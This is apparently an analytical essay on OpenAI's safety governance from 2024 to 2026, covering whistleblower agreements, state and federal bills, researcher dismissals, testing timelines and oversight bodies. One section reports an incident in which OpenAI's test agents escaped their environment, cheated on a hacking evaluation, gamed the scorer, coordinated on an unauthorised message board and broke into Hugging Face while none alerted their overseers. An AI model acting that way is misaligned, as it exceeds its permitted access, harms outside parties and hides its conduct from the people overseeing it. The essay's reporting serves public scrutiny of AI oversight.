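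The last principle is the hardest for any company to accept because it lets an individual employee decide that the proper channels have failed. In a company with hundreds of engineers, one will sooner or later judge this badly and publish something dangerous or commercially valuable. The signatories answered that staff would have no reason to go public if companies built channels that worked.

### The SEC and the senators

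In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. According to a summary by the National Whistleblower Center (2025), an advocacy group, they alleged that OpenAI used restrictive non-disclosure agreements to muzzle would-be whistleblowers. The SEC forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it.

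The whistleblowers went further than Piper's reporting, alleging that OpenAI's agreements restricted what staff could tell the government as well as what they could say in public. They said staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to waive the rewards Congress created to encourage such reports. They also said the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

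The five senators who asked about the 20% computing pledge that month also asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing its non-disparagement agreements and drop other terms that could punish staff for raising concerns. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, then wrote to Altman about OpenAI's alleged use of what his office called "illegally restrictive NDAs". Altman replied in a public post on 1 August that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, along with provisions that let it cancel vested equity, which he said it had never done. He added that OpenAI wanted staff to feel comfortable raising concerns. His post did not mention the exception for mutual agreements.

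### SB 1047

Three weeks later OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047. The California bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from stopping employees who wanted to report safety concerns to state officials.

Kwon argued in a letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that rules for frontier models should be federal because the models affect national security. He warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving, since it would apply to anyone doing business in the state, and that Kwon had not criticised any of its provisions.

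Saunders and Kokotajlo answered OpenAI with their own letter. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed it when lawmakers offered some. They cited the exit agreements, among other episodes, as a reason not to rely on the company's voluntary promises. They also argued that California couldn't wait for Congress, and that a federal law could override the state's if Congress later acted. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position.

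Kwon's point about national security was reasonable, since federal agencies have information and powers that a state lacks. But it is an argument against a state law only if a federal one is likely, and on that question events have supported Saunders and Kokotajlo. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but he didn't adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than on how risky their uses were.

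### SB 53 and the federal bill

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that also protects whistleblowers. It bars frontier model developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers. Large developers must give those employees an anonymous way to report internally.

Those employees are a small group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The final text covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who happens to find a flaw may not be protected. The danger must also be "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues say means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Few employees who notice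 a problem early could be confident that it would cause that much harm.

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The research group LawAI traces the bill partly to anger over OpenAI's exit paperwork. The bill would cover current and former employees who report violations of law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a company's AI technology, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board. According to Senator Coons's office (2025), workers who suffer retaliation could get their jobs back, with back pay and damages.

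Sayidali and colleagues call the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the most robust proposal so far because an employee wouldn't have to identify a broken law. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out both evaluators whom a company hires to test its models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* tracking page still showed it in committee in July 2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, had proposed nearly identical protections, also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By September, Congress had almost finished the defence bill but not yet passed it, according to the government watchdog POGO (2026).

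A third route is the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, which includes a section against retaliation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. This is close to what OpenAI argued for in 2024, except that the draft includes federal rules to replace at least some of the state ones.

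### The dismissals of 2026

Disputes over retaliation have moved from exit contracts to dismissals. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

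Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Early reports, including Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), said an internal investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information, some of which might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, denying wrongdoing and saying the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They also said they were each given a different reason. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying the company told him in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He said he had never shared OpenAI's intellectual property and called the dismissals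 pretextual.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of a hack by the company's AI agents. In a post on X, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

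Wang said the reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. That explains why she still had access, but leaves open whether she used it after she no longer needed it for work.

OpenAI says all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo OpenAI gave NPR, a research leader agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

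Neither side has published enough to settle this. Three people can break the same policy in different ways, so the differing reasons don't show that OpenAI invented them. The company has a fair reason not to describe sensitive information in public, but less reason to withhold the details from the researchers, and Balesni invited it to send them any specific concerns directly. If Korbak is right that he received no dates, examples or written explanation, the people still at OpenAI can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, whatever the company intended.

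The whistleblower protections in SB 53 and the federal bill cover reports to government and to managers, but not conversations with a nonprofit evaluator. In 2024, the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for a protected channel to an independent organisation, which neither measure provides.

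## Testing, oversight and incidents from 2024 to 2026

### How long testers had

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, speech and images, on 13 May 2024, four days before Leike posted his thread. That July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet the launch date. An employee told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the employee said, as quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

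Other tests of GPT-4o ran for much longer. In the system card, the safety report OpenAI publishes with a model, the company said that more than 100 outside testers had worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch and six after it, when some features, including the new voice mode, were still unreleased. But according to a passage quoted in *GPT-4o system card*, a post on LessWrong, METR and another outside testing group, Apollo Research, did their assessments after OpenAI had released the text version, so their findings could not have delayed that release.

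The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had recently been given only days to test OpenAI's new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of that report, says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares the days allowed for o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with the six months allowed for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

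METR complained publicly that it had relatively little time to test o3, less than it had for the earlier o1, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It thought more effort would probably have got better performance from the model, so its results may have understated what o3 could do.

OpenAI denied compromising on safety. It told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received both early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates.

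Automation could explain some of the change, since a computer can run overnight a set of test questions that might have taken people weeks in 2022. The six months before GPT-4's release also included work on making the model safer. But automation mostly speeds up tests that already exist. It helps less with finding a danger that nobody thought to look for, which is what the GPT-4 tester described.

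Running the faster tests on an old model whose flaws took months to find, and checking whether they catch those flaws, would help show whether shorter testing reflects efficiency or haste. So would checking whether launch dates move when testers haven't finished. OpenAI has published neither kind of evidence. METR's complaint points more to haste, because automating OpenAI's own tests doesn't shorten the time an outside group needs. So does the account of GPT-4o in which OpenAI set the launch date first and then had to fit the tests into the time available.

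Outside testers have since gained better access. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without the usual safety restrictions and could read the model's raw reasoning. However, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

### If a rival releases first

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and describes o3 as the first launch under it. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. "High" means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, such as by helping people with some training make a known biological weapon. "Critical" means it could open up new routes. OpenAI says in the framework that it won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and that a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.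 An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

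There is a sensible argument for this. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, holding back a similar one protects few people and may lose customers to the less careful company. It is also better to write the rule down than to make exceptions quietly. Anthropic's safety policy at the time contained a similar provision.

If several companies have such a clause, the least careful developer can lead the others to weaken their safeguards. A second company can lower its safeguards to slightly above that developer's level, and a third can then cite both. Each step may add little risk by itself. OpenAI's leaders would also be judging whether the conditions were met while they were losing customers to the rival, when their judgement would be least reliable. The clause makes OpenAI's strictest promises depend partly on its competitors, though it doesn't prove that the company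 has lowered any safeguard.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after the Superalignment team ended. Fortune (2024) reported that its four directors were Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Its first job was to review OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days. A committee that includes the chief executive is a weak check on him. In September 2024 Altman left, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI dealt with its safety concerns.

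OpenAI put the arrangement in doubt in December 2024, when it proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have held shares and run charitable projects but lost control of the business.

Twelve former employees opposed this in a brief filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them. Former staff also signed an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. The letter warned that the public would lose several protections, including the cap on investors' profits and the directors' primary duty to the mission.

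Opponents of the restructuring won their main demand in May 2025, when OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October on terms it negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company and appoints its directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

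The former employees failed to preserve the profit cap, under which returns above a fixed multiple would have gone to the nonprofit. The Foundation now gains from OpenAI's growth mostly as any large shareholder would. The two boards have nearly the same members, so most of the directors who would have to overrule the company also run it. Kolter is an exception because he sits only on the Foundation's board.

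Paul Christiano, who led research on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021, reportedly joined the committee in September 2026. He would bring it the technical knowledge to question what the company's researchers tell it. Outsiders still can't see whether the committee has ever used its power, or how often.

### Two more teams

In February 2026, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven people who worked on explaining the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation. The closure is weak evidence about how the company tests models.

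The Preparedness team mattered more, because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about the word "disbanded", since nobody disputes that separate leaders now handle separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on self-improving AI.

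TNW also made the case that the change brings safety staff closer to the people building the models, much as Holmes had argued for spreading out the Superalignment researchers. It added that warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them. But safety staff who sit with product teams also work under the same deadlines as those teams. Whether they can object safely depends on who decides their pay and promotion, and on whether Jain can stop a launch when their colleagues want to go ahead. OpenAI has partly addressed this by naming one executive to whom the risk leaders report, but it hasn't explained what she can block.

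### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, and they tried to get the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual limits to see what they could do without them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

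OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

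According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents worked out a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents often acknowledged in their messages that hacking real companies had nothing to do with the task, but most continued. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

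OpenAI's own technical report describes what its staff did before the attack on Hugging Face, which is better evidence about the company than those findings about the models. About a month before a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the alarm led staff back to the board, but those on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The attack followed within weeks.

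This comes close to the definition of safety culture used here, because staff had a warning and stopping would have caused a delay. It fits the phrase "shiny products" less well, because the agents were taking a safety test rather than finishing a product, and the published facts don't show that anyone kept it running to meet a launch date. The staff on call may have misjudged what they saw, but one mistaken decision in June doesn't explain why OpenAI hadn't closed the gap after the earlier sightings.

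Outside experts disagreed about how harshly to judge OpenAI. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that others argued the models might already have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's own rules required a pause. Anthropic had also reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat, and METR had documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. These similar incidents make the agents' behaviour poor evidence that OpenAI was unusually careless, though they don't excuse the missed warnings.

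### Pauses and a cancelled launch

OpenAI slowed its own model development in response to the incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold. Besides the incident, it cited early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

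OpenAI also admitted in the August document that it had not applied its monitoring to every training run and test in which models used tools. It now requires this monitoring for its more capable models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be enough under the new rule.

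OpenAI estimated that monitoring models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models themselves use. This is different from the 20% it promised in 2023 for research on aligning superintelligent systems, but OpenAI could probably count monitoring toward that promise under Altman's later wording, "safety efforts across the entire company".

The new controls soon failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The second lapse shows that the August work was incomplete, but OpenAI also stopped its most valuable research over a much smaller failure than the one in July.

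During that second pause, OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Smith (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*. This is the clearest known case since 2023 of the company giving up a product because of its own tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the decision set OpenAI back by weeks rather than a whole generation of models. The company was also under pressure from lawmakers and preparing to sell shares to the public, and another incident would have been very expensive. Both its commercial interest and its safety commitments favored cancelling the launch, so it is hard to tell which one moved its leaders.

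OpenAI has also begun writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. This work partly meets David Robinson's request in his essay that October, although OpenAI mostly judges its own safety cases, whereas nuclear operators have to convince a regulator.

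### Outsiders inside the company

In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff spend six weeks on site, starting in early December, examining how OpenAI tests models for problems such as deception. They can read the raw reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce says this access is not "employee-like". Transluce accepts no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI can remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee receives the full version.

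Because unreleased systems took part in the Hugging Face attack, the ban on publishing results about internal models may mean the public learns least about the models that most need outside scrutiny. California and EU rules help only partly. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet them, covers the company's released models but only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

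Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees can tell assessors what the assessors have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

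Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right, though the programme still gives evaluators far more access than METR had to o3 in 2025. METR is due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests missed.

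Outside assessors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and the October firings may have made that harder. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), the three dismissed researchers wrote that before the firings, staff could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult independent safety organisations. They also wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Because the three have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, their praise for its earlier culture carries some weight, and it is some evidence against the claim that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety by 2024.

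### OpenAI and its competitors

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, with Anthropic slightly ahead on points, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI and Meta were well behind. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling systems smarter than people, the problem the Superalignment team was meant to solve.

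The index relies heavily on published policies and companies' survey answers, so a company can score well for having a rule whether or not its managers follow it under pressure. This edition came out before the Hugging Face incident, and a policy that seemed sound in 2025 would not have shown how staff would handle the alarm on 27 June.
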